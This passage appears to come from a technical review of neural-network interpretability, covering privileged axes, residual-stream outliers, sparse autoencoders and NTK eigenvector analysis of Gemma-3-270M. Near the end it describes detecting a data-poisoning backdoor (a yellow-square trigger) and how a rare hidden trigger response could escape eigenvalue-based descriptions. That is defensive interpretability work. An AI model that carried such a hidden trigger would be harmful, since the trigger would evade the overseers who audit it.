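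Networks can also share patterns without sharing units. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions in vision networks of varied designs and found some that recur across networks. A dimension can be a direction across many units, so this finding is compatible with both hypotheses.

To test whether the shared axes help a network do its task, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an extra loss term that pushed one layer's units either towards or away from those of a reference network. Networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away at every layer tested, and the difference was larger for deeper layers. But matching a trained network's units also gives the new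 network information about how to solve the task, while avoiding them may interfere with learning. A better comparison would push networks towards a rotated copy of the reference, which has the same geometry but different axes.

### How a nonlinearity can favour particular axes

Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU make some axes better than others because they act on each unit separately. The proof above showed that the next layer generally can't undo a rotation applied before a ReLU. That explains why the axes matter within one network, but not why two networks should develop the same ones.

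A small example suggests how they could. Take the target

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂).

The slope of f changes abruptly only on the lines x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0. A ReLU network's slope can change only where one of its units switches on or off. A network with just two hidden units that computes f must therefore have one unit that switches at x₁ = 0 and another that switches at x₂ = 0, so all such networks have the same tunings, up to order and scale. Units that respond to the diagonals x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ would put the bends in the wrong places. With linear units and a linear target, the diagonals would work just as well.

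Extra units weaken this constraint because the network can split units into copies or add units whose effects cancel. Even a network of minimal size may have several solutions, such as the six two-unit solutions to XOR described above. Harder tasks should allow fewer solutions. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) develops this idea into a mathematical account in which the task's constraints produce shared axes. This could explain why edge detectors appear in both brains and networks, although the argument applies most directly to networks with few spare units.

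### Axes in the residual stream

Transformers provide a test case without this mechanism. For each token (a word or part of a word), a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. The reading and writing are linear, so the weight matrices can undo any rotation of the stream, as in a linear network. In theory, its individual coordinates should have no special meaning.

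Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found that individual coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Tim Dettmers had observed that in large transformers, certain coordinates take values up to 20 times as large as any other. Elhage and colleagues saw such outliers in a model with 200 million parameters, in 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates of a typical layer. As a more general test, they calculated the kurtosis of the activations, a ratio based on fourth powers that is 3 for Gaussian numbers and higher when a few values are much larger than the rest. If each feature pointed in a random direction, the kurtosis should be about 3. It was far higher, and randomly rotating the same activations brought it down to almost exactly 3. The rotation doesn't change the kernel, so the outliers could not have been found from the kernel alone.

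They then looked for the cause:

- **Normalization:** the standard step that rescales the stream treats coordinates slightly differently. Replacing it with a version that doesn't left the outliers in place.
- **Rounding:** computers store numbers with limited precision, which could favour some axes. But rotating a trained model hardly changed its loss.
- **Training in rotated axes:** they put a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers and trained from scratch. The model learned equally well. The outliers now appeared along the axes that the layers used for computation, while the kurtosis in the stream itself was about 3.

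When every read and write had its own random rotation, the outliers almost vanished and performance again didn't drop, so performance doesn't depend on them. Elhage and colleagues provisionally attributed the outliers to the optimizer, Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter according to its recent gradients.

The direction of Adam's step depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. For example, if two parameters have gradient (1, 0.1), ordinary gradient descent moves mostly along the first parameter, and it would take the same step if we described the parameters in rotated axes. Adam's first step moves both parameters by about the same amount, along a diagonal. In axes rotated by 45 degrees, the gradient is (0.78, 0.64), and moving equally along those axes is a step along the first original parameter.

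A follow-up by Caples and Neuhaus, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, reproduced the outliers in a model with 12 million parameters and attributed them to Adam after comparing it with ordinary gradient descent. Zhang, Maes and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, found that Adam trains transformers less well after a random rotation of the parameter space. This is consistent with the harmless rotations of Elhage and colleagues, who rotated what passes between the layers and the stream, whereas Zhang and colleagues rotated the parameters.

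Outliers show that some coordinates are unusual, but not that they carry the same information in different models. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested this with 12 language models from six families. They paired each unit of a target system (either another language model or fMRI voxels from people reading the same sentences) with the single most correlated coordinate of a model's residual stream, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences.

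| Target | Correlation with the model's own axes | After a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Other language models | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.065 | 0.054 |
| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.071 | 0.052 |

The differences are small but consistent. All 12 models matched the brain data better in their own axes than in random rotations, and the models in every pair also matched each other better. The models' own axes also did better on average for linguistic features, by 0.018 for grammatical correctness up to 0.054 for ratings of how strongly a word evokes the senses. Linear readouts of these features relied on fewer coordinates in the models' own axes than in any of the random rotations.

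De Varda and colleagues then searched for the rotation of the model's axes that gave the best match. The rotated axes matched other models and linguistic features far better than the model's own axes did, and matched brain data somewhat better. One rotation, fitted to all 16 feature tasks together, worked about as well as a separate rotation for each task. So a single set of axes, different from the model's own, lines up well with many of these features. De Varda and colleagues call the model's own axes "partially canonical".

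Training produces most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models trained from different starting weights, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, which was not statistically significant, and 0.014 after 143,000 steps. Most of the increase came after step 30,000. Adam and the transformer's other hidden units, which do have a pointwise nonlinearity, may both contribute. If a coordinate of the stream receives most of its input from a few such units, it may inherit their tuning.

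*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reaches what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the residual streams of separately trained transformers differ by an essentially random rotation. McCann fitted a single rotation between two models on one batch of activations, which was enough to transfer learned feature directions from one to the other without retraining. The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions, because an advantage of 0.02 in correlation leaves room for a rotation that looks almost random. Both papers also found that a fitted rotation reveals much more agreement than the original coordinates. In the residual stream, geometry accounts for most of what models share, and tuning accounts for a small but real part.

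### When features share units

A unit can be special without representing a single feature. The superposition hypothesis explains polysemantic neurons by proposing that networks represent more features than they have units, so several features share each unit. This works if the features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input, because the network then rarely confuses them.

Networks are harder to compare when features share units. In *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025) calculated how sharing affects the correlation between matched units, assuming uncorrelated features of equal strength. If a unit in one network represents a single feature and its best match in the other mixes n features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, or 0.58 for three features. Suppose instead that both networks put two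 features on each unit, but one groups them as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on. Matched units then have a correlation of only 0.5, even though the networks represent the same features.

To see whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct 64 features, each present in 10% of inputs. On the features that both networks in a pair had learned, almost every unit had a correlation below 0.5 with its best match in the other network. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on each network and matched the dictionary entries instead of the units. This raised the soft matching score to nearly 1 for networks with 32 units. The score also rose sharply with 16 units but fell with eight, perhaps because those two networks had learned few of the same features.

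The results were mixed in larger networks, which were pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers trained on ImageNet from different starting weights. Sparse autoencoders raised the score in both transformer layers tested and in a deep layer of ResNet50, but lowered it in an intermediate layer. Longon and colleagues suggest that this layer's features were simple enough to need little untangling, so the autoencoder's errors lowered the score more than the untangling raised it.

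They also used the networks to predict fMRI responses to photographs. Linear regression from the dictionary entries was 13.9% better than regression from the units for ResNet50, and 3.5% better for the vision transformer. These figures are for one person, but three others showed similar patterns.

A better choice of axes cannot explain the gain in predicting brain responses, because Longon and colleagues used ridge regression, which gives the same predictions after any rotation of the units. A sparse autoencoder also changes the kernel, because it adds a nonlinearity and has more outputs. The new kernel may suit the brain data better because the autoencoder has recovered the network's features, or because it has built new ones. Longon and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility, which they could not rule out because nobody knows the true features of ResNet50.

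### Sparse autoencoders and uniqueness

If units aren't the features, dictionary entries might be. Longon and colleagues prove that two networks with the same sparse features would give perfectly matching dictionaries if the features are sparse enough, the networks mix them in a sufficiently regular way, and the dictionary-learning method recovers them exactly. In practice, at least one of these conditions seems to fail. Longon and colleagues cite two 2025 papers on the method's limitations, Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features* and Leask and colleagues' *Sparse autoencoders do not find canonical units of analysis*.

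Two different dictionaries can fit the same activations. Suppose a layer has separate directions for red, blue, circle and square, and every input is a red or blue circle or square. One dictionary has an entry for each of the four properties, two of which are active on any input. Another has an entry for each of the four objects, only one of which is active. Both reconstruct every activation perfectly, so if the autoencoder allows two active entries, reconstruction error does not favor either dictionary. If it penalizes total activation, it will learn the object dictionary, because a red circle takes 1.41 units of activation with one diagonal entry and 2 with separate entries for red and circle. The features it finds therefore depend on the penalty, and someone looking for "red" would not find it as a single entry.

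This ambiguity differs from the one caused by rotations that leave a kernel unchanged. Sparsity rules out most rotations, but it can leave several dictionaries that are equally or almost equally good. A dictionary entry can still help predict or change a network's behaviour, but finding it with one autoencoder is weak evidence that the network has that feature rather than a related one.

### Eigenfunctions explained by wiring

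Facts about neurons can explain why a system has certain eigenfunctions, because the neurons determine the kernel, even though the kernel doesn't determine the neurons. Bordelon and Pehlevan give an example in a model of visual cortex with two types of cell. Simple cells respond to both the angle of a striped pattern and the position of its stripes, while complex cells ignore the position. A larger share of complex cells makes it easier to learn labels that depend only on the angle. If all the cells are complex, no amount of data is enough to learn a label that depends on position, because no eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue varies with position.

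*Mapping Connectomic Structure to Function(s) in Cerebellar-like Networks using Kernel Regression* (Dorrell and Latham, 2026) does the same for wiring. Its main example is the mushroom body, a part of the fly's brain that classifies smells. About 50 types of input signal reach some 2,000 Kenyon cells, each of which receives about seven inputs. Learning happens mainly in the connections from these cells to the output neurons, so the system closely resembles kernel regression with a fixed hidden layer.

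Older models assumed that the wiring into the Kenyon cells was random, but electron microscopy has since shown that some inputs connect to more cells than others. It has also shown that some inputs form groups, so that a cell connected to one member is likely to be connected to the rest. Dorrell and Latham represent these patterns with a simplified model instead of using the measured connections. In the model, each cell's input weights come from a Gaussian distribution with covariance Σ. The weights of a well-connected input have a larger variance, and inputs in the same group have correlated weights.

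For very many ReLU cells, the kernel is

k(x, x′) = (|u| |u′| / π) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ], with u = Σ^(1/2) x and u′ = Σ^(1/2) x′,

where θ is the angle between u and u′. The wiring therefore stretches the inputs before the kernel compares them, much as a gradient step does in the analysis by Lobo and colleagues. In the fly, however, the wiring pattern seems to be genetic, since it develops without neural activity.

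Take three inputs of variance one, with a correlation of 0.5 between the weights of the first two, and data spread evenly over a sphere. The variance of the weights is then 1.5 along the sum of the first two inputs, 1 along the third input and 0.5 along the difference of the first two. For linear functions, the eigenvalue is exactly one sixth of this variance:

| Function to learn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
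| x₁ + x₂ (activity of the whole group) | 0.25 |
| x₃ (the ungrouped input) | 0.17 |
| x₁ − x₂ (difference within the group) | 0.083 |

The output neuron learns to respond to the group as a whole three times as fast as it learns to tell the group's members apart. Functions that depend on a single input also become easier to learn when that input connects to more cells. This would help a fly recognize smells that activate a whole group of inputs, or a few important smells that activate a single well-connected input.

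In a more realistic simulation, only the most active 10% of cells responded to each input, and the wiring patterns came from connection probabilities instead of weight sizes. The main conclusions held, although grouping affected the leading eigenfunctions somewhat differently. The illustrations for both versions of the model use only three inputs. Nobody has yet tested the predictions by changing the correlations in a fly's wiring.

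The explanation also can't be reversed to recover the full wiring from the kernel. In the Gaussian model, the kernel depends on the wiring through Σ, which describes the whole population of cells. An experimenter who knew every eigenfunction and eigenvalue could infer that two inputs tend to share targets, but not which Kenyon cells they share.

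## Kernel eigenvectors as a tool for interpreting trained models

A kernel's eigenvectors may match features that people would recognize, even though the kernel doesn't determine the neurons behind it. One can test this by computing the empirical NTK of a trained network on a dataset and comparing the kernel's top eigenvectors with known properties of the inputs. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin did this for three networks. Two of them, a perceptron with one hidden layer and a one-layer transformer, had learned modular addition. The third was Gemma-3-270M, a Google language model with 270 million parameters.

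Lin starts from the conjecture that kernel regression with the NTK from the end of training gives roughly the same outputs as the trained network. Atanasov and colleagues found that this approximation works well for some networks and less well for others. When it works well and a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, the top eigenvectors should account for most of the network's output. They could still be hard to interpret, so Lin compared them with features known in advance.

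### From eigenvectors to scores

An eigenvector u_i of the kernel matrix has one entry for each example in the dataset. Lin treats each entry as the strength of a candidate feature on that example. If the entries are large for passages that continue with a verb and near zero for the rest, the eigenvector is a candidate for a "verb" feature.

A standard formula extends the eigenvector to inputs outside the dataset:

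u_i(x) = (1/λ_i) Σ_j K(x, x_j) u_ij = ∇f(x)·v_i / √λ_i.

Here ∇f(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and v_i is the direction in parameter space paired with u_i in the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian. The score is large when a small step along v_i would greatly change the output at x. For an example in the dataset, the formula gives the original entry.

The Jacobian of a language model is too large to store. A single row for Gemma-3-270M has 270 million entries, which take up about a gigabyte, and there is one row for every combination of an example and a possible next token. Lin used Lanczos iteration, which finds approximate top eigenvectors without building the Jacobian or the kernel matrix. It only requires multiplying the kernel matrix K = JJᵀ by a vector q, which takes two steps. First, backpropagating the sum of the outputs, weighted by the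 entries of q, gives Jᵀq, a direction in parameter space. Then the rates at which the outputs change along that direction are the entries of J(Jᵀq).

The iteration starts with a random vector, multiplies it by K, subtracts the parts that lie along earlier vectors, rescales the result to length one, and repeats. Multiplying by K amplifies eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the vectors soon span a space that nearly contains the top ones. After k steps, it remains only to find the eigenvectors of a k-by-k matrix.

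### Modular addition in a perceptron

The perceptron adds two numbers a and b modulo p = 29. It has 512 hidden units that square their weighted sums, and it trained on 70% of the 841 possible pairs. Around epoch 90, well after it had fitted the training pairs, its test accuracy jumped from 0% to 100%.

In the trained network, the eigenvalues drop sharply at two points, which mark off two blocks of 56 eigenvectors each. Lin found that the first block consists of waves in a alone and waves in b alone. Each number has 28 waves, a sine and a cosine at each of 14 frequencies. The second block consists of waves in a + b and in a − b, again 28 of each.

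Single eigenvectors don't match single waves, because the eigenvectors in a block mix the waves. Lin therefore compared whole subspaces, using the overlap

Σ_ij (u_i·w_j)²,

where the u_i are the eigenvectors in a block and the w_j are the 28 waves in a family, all scaled to length one. The overlap is 28 if the block contains the whole family, however the eigenvectors mix the waves. It came to about 27.5 for the first block and 26.5 for the second. A random block of 56 directions would score about 2.

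The first block is less informative than this suggests, because it was already there before training. We can see why from the kernel for the input weights. In a very wide network of this kind with random weights, that kernel is proportional to (x·x′)². Each input encodes its two numbers as arbitrary symbols, so x·x′ simply counts how many of them match in position. Over all 841 pairs, (x·x′)² has these eigenvalues:

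| Functions of the input | How many | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 60 |
| Functions of a alone, averaging zero | 28 | 31 |
| Functions of b alone, averaging zero | 28 | 31 |
| Everything else | 784 | 2 |

The 56 functions in the middle rows form the first block. They include all 28 waves in a, but only because every function of a that averages to zero is a sum of such waves. The block also contains a detector for a = 7 (minus its average). The kernel at initialization treats all the numbers as interchangeable, so Lin's suggestion in the first version that one could perhaps have predicted the network's use of waves from this kernel seems too strong. A later appendix attributes the block to the input encoding and the symmetry of the dataset.

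The second block is much better evidence. Before training, its 56 waves have the same eigenvalue as hundreds of other functions in the last row, which is also why a fixed kernel needs so many examples for this task. Training raises the eigenvalues of the sum and difference waves above the others. Lin found that the alignment of this block with the waves rose fastest near the onset of grokking, but the plots in the first version show the alignment starting to rise well before the jump in accuracy and continuing to rise afterwards. Both blocks also appeared, with the expected sizes, for p = 19, 23 and 31.

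We can compare these results with the algorithm because earlier work had already derived the trained weights. Each hidden unit has one frequency ω and computes

[cos(ωa + φ₁) + cos(ωb + φ₂)]².

Expanding the square gives a sum wave, cos(ω(a + b) + φ₁ + φ₂), a difference wave, cos(ω(a − b) + φ₁ − φ₂), and waves in a and b alone. The unit's weight to the output for answer q is cos(ωq + φ₁ + φ₂). When this weight multiplies the sum wave, the phases cancel in one term, leaving cos(ω(a + b − q)). That term adds up over the units and is largest when q is the correct answer. The other terms keep phases that vary from unit to unit, so they average out.

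The difference waves therefore contribute almost nothing to the answer, although they make up half of the second block. The block also doesn't show that each unit has a single frequency, or that its output phase is the sum of its input phases, a relation the algorithm depends on.

### More features than units

The first version of the paper had a superposition experiment in place of the transformer and the language model. The network is a standard toy model that compresses 50 features into a smaller hidden layer and reconstructs them:

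f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each feature has 0.8 times the weight of the previous one in the loss. With ten hidden units, the network stores only the most important features if features are dense, but more than ten if they are sparse.

In every setting that Lin tried, the kernel's eigenvalues dropped sharply after the 50th, and there were 50 features in total. An earlier drop separated the features that the network could reconstruct from those it couldn't. So the eigenvalues show how many features there are even when the network has a different number of units.

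The top eigenvectors of the theoretically correct kernel match only the important features. This kernel includes the loss weights, which make the last feature's output count about 56,000 times less than the first's. When Lin raised the loss weights to the power 0.3, which shrinks this ratio to about 27, the top eigenvectors matched nearly all 50 features one to one. However, Lin chose that power from several by checking the matches, which requires knowing the features in advance. The task also makes matching easier because every feature has its own output.

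### A transformer, one weight matrix at a time

The transformer learned the same kind of addition but used only a few frequencies. Which ones it used depended on the random seed, not just the data and architecture, so finding them in the kernel is a harder test than the one on the perceptron.

Lin split the NTK into a separate kernel for each weight matrix. The table covers four extra runs that Lin made as a robustness check. It gives the overlap with the waves at each run's own frequencies, as a percentage of the maximum. For the last two matrices, Lin reported two successive groups of eigenvectors.

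| Weight matrix | Waves | 2 frequencies, 100% test accuracy | 4 frequencies, 96.9% | 3 frequencies, 91.9% | 4 frequencies, 67.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | In a and b | 93 | 83 | 78 | 63 |
| Hidden layer, input | In a and b | 96 | 92 | 77 | 68 |
| Hidden layer, output (first group) | In a and b | 73 | 91 | 62 | 67 |
| Hidden layer, output (second group) | In a + b | 68 | 54 | 38 | 43 |
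| Final layer (first group) | In a + b | 99 | 80 | 71 | 55 |
| Final layer (second group) | In a and b | 99 | 86 | 60 | 54 |

The overlap for a control set of waves never exceeded 0.3, where the maximum was between 4 and 8. Alignment was generally weaker in runs with lower test accuracy. The sum waves appeared only from the hidden layer's output matrix onwards, as expected if the hidden layer produces them by combining waves in a and b.

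To interpret the table, it helps to know what these kernels contain. Suppose a weight matrix receives activations r(x), and let g(x) be the gradient of the output with respect to what the matrix produces. Lin showed that the matrix's kernel is then a product,

K_W(x, x′) = [g(x)·g(x′)] [r(x)·r(x′)].

The first factor compares how the rest of the network uses the matrix's output, and the second compares the activations entering the matrix. For the last matrix before the network's output, g doesn't depend on x, so the kernel is the dot product of the incoming activations, up to a constant. The same is true of the hidden layer's output matrix in a one-layer transformer. For these two matrices, the eigenvectors are the same as those from principal component analysis (PCA) of the incoming activations without subtracting the mean. The gradient adds information beyond this PCA only for earlier matrices,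 where g varies with the input.

A high overlap therefore means that a pattern is available at a matrix, but the network may compute it elsewhere. For example, the known algorithm takes its answer from the sum waves, but the waves in a and b still have a high overlap at the final layer, probably because they remain in the residual stream from earlier steps.

A layerwise kernel can narrow a search to a layer or a weight matrix, but it doesn't single out a unit either, because both of its factors are dot products, which stay the same if we rotate r or g. Someone looking for a circuit still has to work out which units carry the pattern and how they connect.

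### Grammar in Gemma-3-270M

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Lin used grammar as a stand-in. The inputs were passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each passage stopped before a word, and the labels described that word. Eight labels were parts of speech, such as noun and verb, and six were finer properties, such as plural or past tense, which a language-processing program called Stanza assigned. Lin kept a finer property if it had at least 30 examples and 12 different words and didn't nearly duplicate another label.

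For each label, Lin searched the top eigenvectors of the layerwise kernels for the best match, then searched the principal components of the model's activations with the same budget. Lin measured each match by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the label scores higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The best eigenvector beat the best principal component on 13 of the 14 labels. In three further samples of passages, it won on 14 of 14, 11 of 14 and 11 of 13, by about 0.03 on average. These are some of the results from the first of those samples:

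| Next word | Best eigenvector | Best principal component | Layer of best eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitive | 0.98 | 0.89 | 15 |
| Past tense | 0.98 | 0.96 | 16 |
| Noun | 0.97 | 0.93 | 16 |
| Verb | 0.93 | 0.92 | 12 |
| Punctuation | 0.89 | 0.89 | 14 |
| Pronoun | 0.86 | 0.78 | 17 |
| Singular | 0.77 | 0.72 | 15 |

Choosing the best of many candidates raises the score, but not by enough to explain these results. For a label with 30 examples, the best of 1,000 random scorings would typically reach about 0.67, even if one chose it and tested it on the same passages. The lowest winning score in the three extra samples was 0.76.

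The search shows that the set of eigenvectors contains a good noun detector, but it needs the labels to find it. Someone who had never heard of nouns would have to find the detector by reading the eigenvectors' highest-scoring passages. Lin gives three examples where this works. For one eigenvector in layer 16, the next word is an infinitive in all of the top 20 passages. Fifteen of these passages end in "to" and the others end in words such as "didn't" or "can", so the eigenvector isn't just detecting the word "to". For an eigenvector in layer 15, the next word is a noun in 19 of the top 20 passages and a proper noun in the other. Lin chose these examples because they were especially clear, so we can't infer from them what a typical eigenvector looks like.

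The comparison may also favour the NTK. The labels describe the next word, which the model's outputs predict, and the NTK is built from gradients of those outputs. PCA finds the directions in which activations vary most, whether or not they affect the prediction. The NTK's advantage is useful to anyone who wants to explain outputs, but it could disappear for labels such as the topic of the story.

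The layer containing the best eigenvector varies more between samples than the score does. Across the three extra samples, the best eigenvector for verbs came from layers 12, 16 and 14, though the best one for proper nouns always came from layer 12. The residual stream passes information forward, so several layers may match a label almost equally well, and small differences between samples then determine which layer scores highest.

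### Testing whether the model uses a feature

Lin states that these results are correlational. An eigenvector can match a grammatical category even if the model would make the same predictions without it, as with the difference waves in the perceptron.

The perceptron would be a good place to start testing. Its hidden activations are sums of waves, so one could subtract the difference waves from every unit's activation and run the rest of the network as usual. Based on the known algorithm, accuracy should barely change, while subtracting the sum waves instead should reduce it to chance. Only an intervention would distinguish the two families, because they have similar standing in the kernel.

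For Gemma, one could find the direction in a layer's activations that best predicts the infinitive eigenvector's scores, then remove that direction while the model reads new stories. If the model uses the feature, it should get worse at predicting infinitives but stay about as good at predicting other words. Removing the best principal component, and random directions with the same variance, would show how much damage to expect from any removal. A null result would be harder to interpret, because the score depends on g as well as r and so may not be a linear function of the activations. In that case, removing one direction might leave much of the feature in place.

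(Moving the parameters along v_i would be a weaker test, since a small step is bound to change the outputs on the dataset along u_i.)

Removing single units might have little visible effect even if the feature matters. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers on two unrelated groups of parity tasks. They pruned neurons, starting with those whose removal least affected a task in the first group, and retrained briefly on that task after heavy pruning. Often the network could still partly do the second group's task, because the two tasks shared some neurons. The amount of sharing varied with the random seed. When they added a penalty that pushes whole neurons towards zero, they could prune more and remove the unwanted task reliably.

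For models where deleting every part in turn would take too long, they also estimated the change in loss from deleting a part as the sum of −θ_k ∂L/∂θ_k over the part's parameters. This takes a single gradient and, unlike a kernel, keeps the parameters separate. But it is only a first-order estimate of a large change, so it is better for choosing which units to test than for replacing the test.

### Grouping examples by their gradients

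Researchers have also used gradient similarity to sort examples into skills. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) proposes that language models learn many separate skills, and that predictions that rely on the same skill should have similar loss gradients. The method scales each gradient to length one, computes the angle between every pair, and uses these angles to cluster the examples. For a network with one output and squared error, the loss gradient is the output gradient times the error, so the cosine of the angle is the NTK divided by the lengths of the two output gradients, with its sign flipped when the errors have opposite signs.

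The experiment took 10,000 tokens that a model with 19 million parameters predicted correctly and confidently, and divided them into 400 clusters. Many of the clusters were coherent. In most, the model predicted the same token each time, usually for a recognizable reason, but one contained different numbers that each continued a sequence.

Clustering puts each token in one group, which assumes that each prediction uses only one skill. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* says this assumption is probably unrealistic. Eigenvectors are more flexible because a past-tense verb can score highly on both an eigenvector for verbs and one for the past tense. The paper warns that clusters provide examples of skills to study but not a mechanistic understanding of them.

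Some skills become visible only when changes in the loss are separated by direction in parameter space. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. Clustering examples by how their loss fell during training recovered the digits of the answer but not carrying, since no cluster had more than 51% carries. When the paper instead tracked loss changes along separate eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, it found clusters for carrying too. The Hessian is closely related to the NTK. For squared error, it is approximately JᵀJ, whose eigenvectors are the v_i that pair with the NTK's eigenvectors.

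A related method compares examples by their losses instead of their gradients. Maxwell Adam (*The Loss Kernel*, 2025) perturbs the weights at random and measures the covariance between the losses on two examples, which is how strongly they rise and fall together. If the perturbations are small and equally likely in all directions, this covariance is proportional to the dot product of the two loss gradients. Once the network fits both examples almost perfectly, those gradients are close to zero, but larger perturbations can still reveal a connection between the losses. Adam uses the method to map how Inception-v1, an image classifier, groups ImageNet photographs.

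### Explaining outputs by training examples

A kernel can also explain an output by pointing to training examples. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, built a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network. Its output for class c is

Σ_i W_ci K(x, x_i) + b_c,

where the x_i are the training examples and the weights W_ci come from fitting the training labels. Each term is the contribution of one training example. For K, they summed the empirical NTK over classes and scaled it so that every input has similarity one with itself.

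They tested the surrogate by ranking test inputs by the probability it gave to the correct class, then comparing this ranking with the real network's. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was between 0.70 and 0.88. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it was 0.78, so the two models ordered about 89% of pairs of inputs the same way. A kernel from the last layer's activations reached only 0.63, but one that combined activations from several layers reached 0.77. The surrogate learns from the true labels, so the models may agree partly because the same images are easy for both.

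A test with tampered data is more convincing. Engel and colleagues put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave them all the same wrong label. The trained network then gave that label to any test image with a square. To detect these images, the researchers used a kernel to find the five training images most similar to each test image, and flagged the test image if at least three of the five had been tampered with. With the NTK, this method caught every image with a square and raised almost no false alarms. With the last-layer kernel, it caught about half, and nearly all its alarms were false.

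Explanations of this kind usually show a few of the most influential training examples. Engel and colleagues found that this can mislead, because the top examples contributed little compared with the bulk of the training set. Interpreting an eigenvector from its top 20 passages probably carries the same risk.

Computation time was a serious obstacle. The kernel took 389 hours to compute for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours for the language model BERT. Projecting each gradient onto 10,240 random directions cut this to about one hour for ResNet-18 and 22 minutes for BERT, with only a small loss of agreement. The random projection nearly preserves dot products, but it mixes the parameters together, so we can no longer tell which layer a similarity came from.

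### Ranking features by eigenvalue

Greenspan, Lin and colleagues want to build a general approach to interpretability on ideas like these. They borrow from renormalization, which physicists use to replace a detailed description of a system with a coarser one that still predicts its large-scale behaviour. In the kernel version, the features are eigenfunctions, ranked by relevance according to their eigenvalues. Keeping only the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalues are above a cutoff gives a coarse description of the network, and lowering the cutoff adds detail.

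Greenspan and colleagues hope it will be possible to prove that nothing below the cutoff can change a chosen behaviour by more than a set amount. Current interpretability tools don't provide this kind of worst-case guarantee. The proposal is a research agenda, and Greenspan and colleagues say they don't know which of the methods will carry over from physics.

Rare behaviour is a difficulty because an eigenvalue is an average over the data. Suppose a network has a hidden response to a trigger phrase, and its kernel equals 1 between any two inputs with the trigger and 0 between those inputs and all others. If one input in a million contains the phrase, the eigenvalue is 0.000001, and any practical cutoff would discard it. Kernel regression without that eigenfunction outputs zero on every input with the trigger, however strong the real response is. Adding more such inputs to the dataset would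 raise the eigenvalue, but that requires already knowing the trigger. Greenspan and colleagues list a similar failure, in which a feature shrinks as the description gets coarser but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. A guarantee would therefore have to bound the effect of what is discarded, and small eigenvalues alone don't do that.

They also ask whether kernel features could fix some known problems of sparse autoencoders. Different training runs give different dictionaries, a dictionary can miss features or split one into several, and its entries may not reflect how the network computes. Eigenvectors avoid the first problem, since a given network and dataset determine them except where eigenvalues are tied. But they must be orthogonal, a constraint sparse autoencoders don't place on their features. Lin's results also don't show whether eigenvectors are closer to the network's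 computation.

Lin's only baseline for Gemma was PCA, and Greenspan and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders generally give more interpretable features than PCA does. Comparing eigenvectors directly with sparse autoencoders has since become easier. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of the Gemma 3 models, including the 270-million-parameter model, and Google DeepMind (2025) released them that December. One could score the autoencoders' features and the eigenvectors on the same passages and grammar labels, then remove the highest-scoring of each from the model and compare the effects on its predictions.
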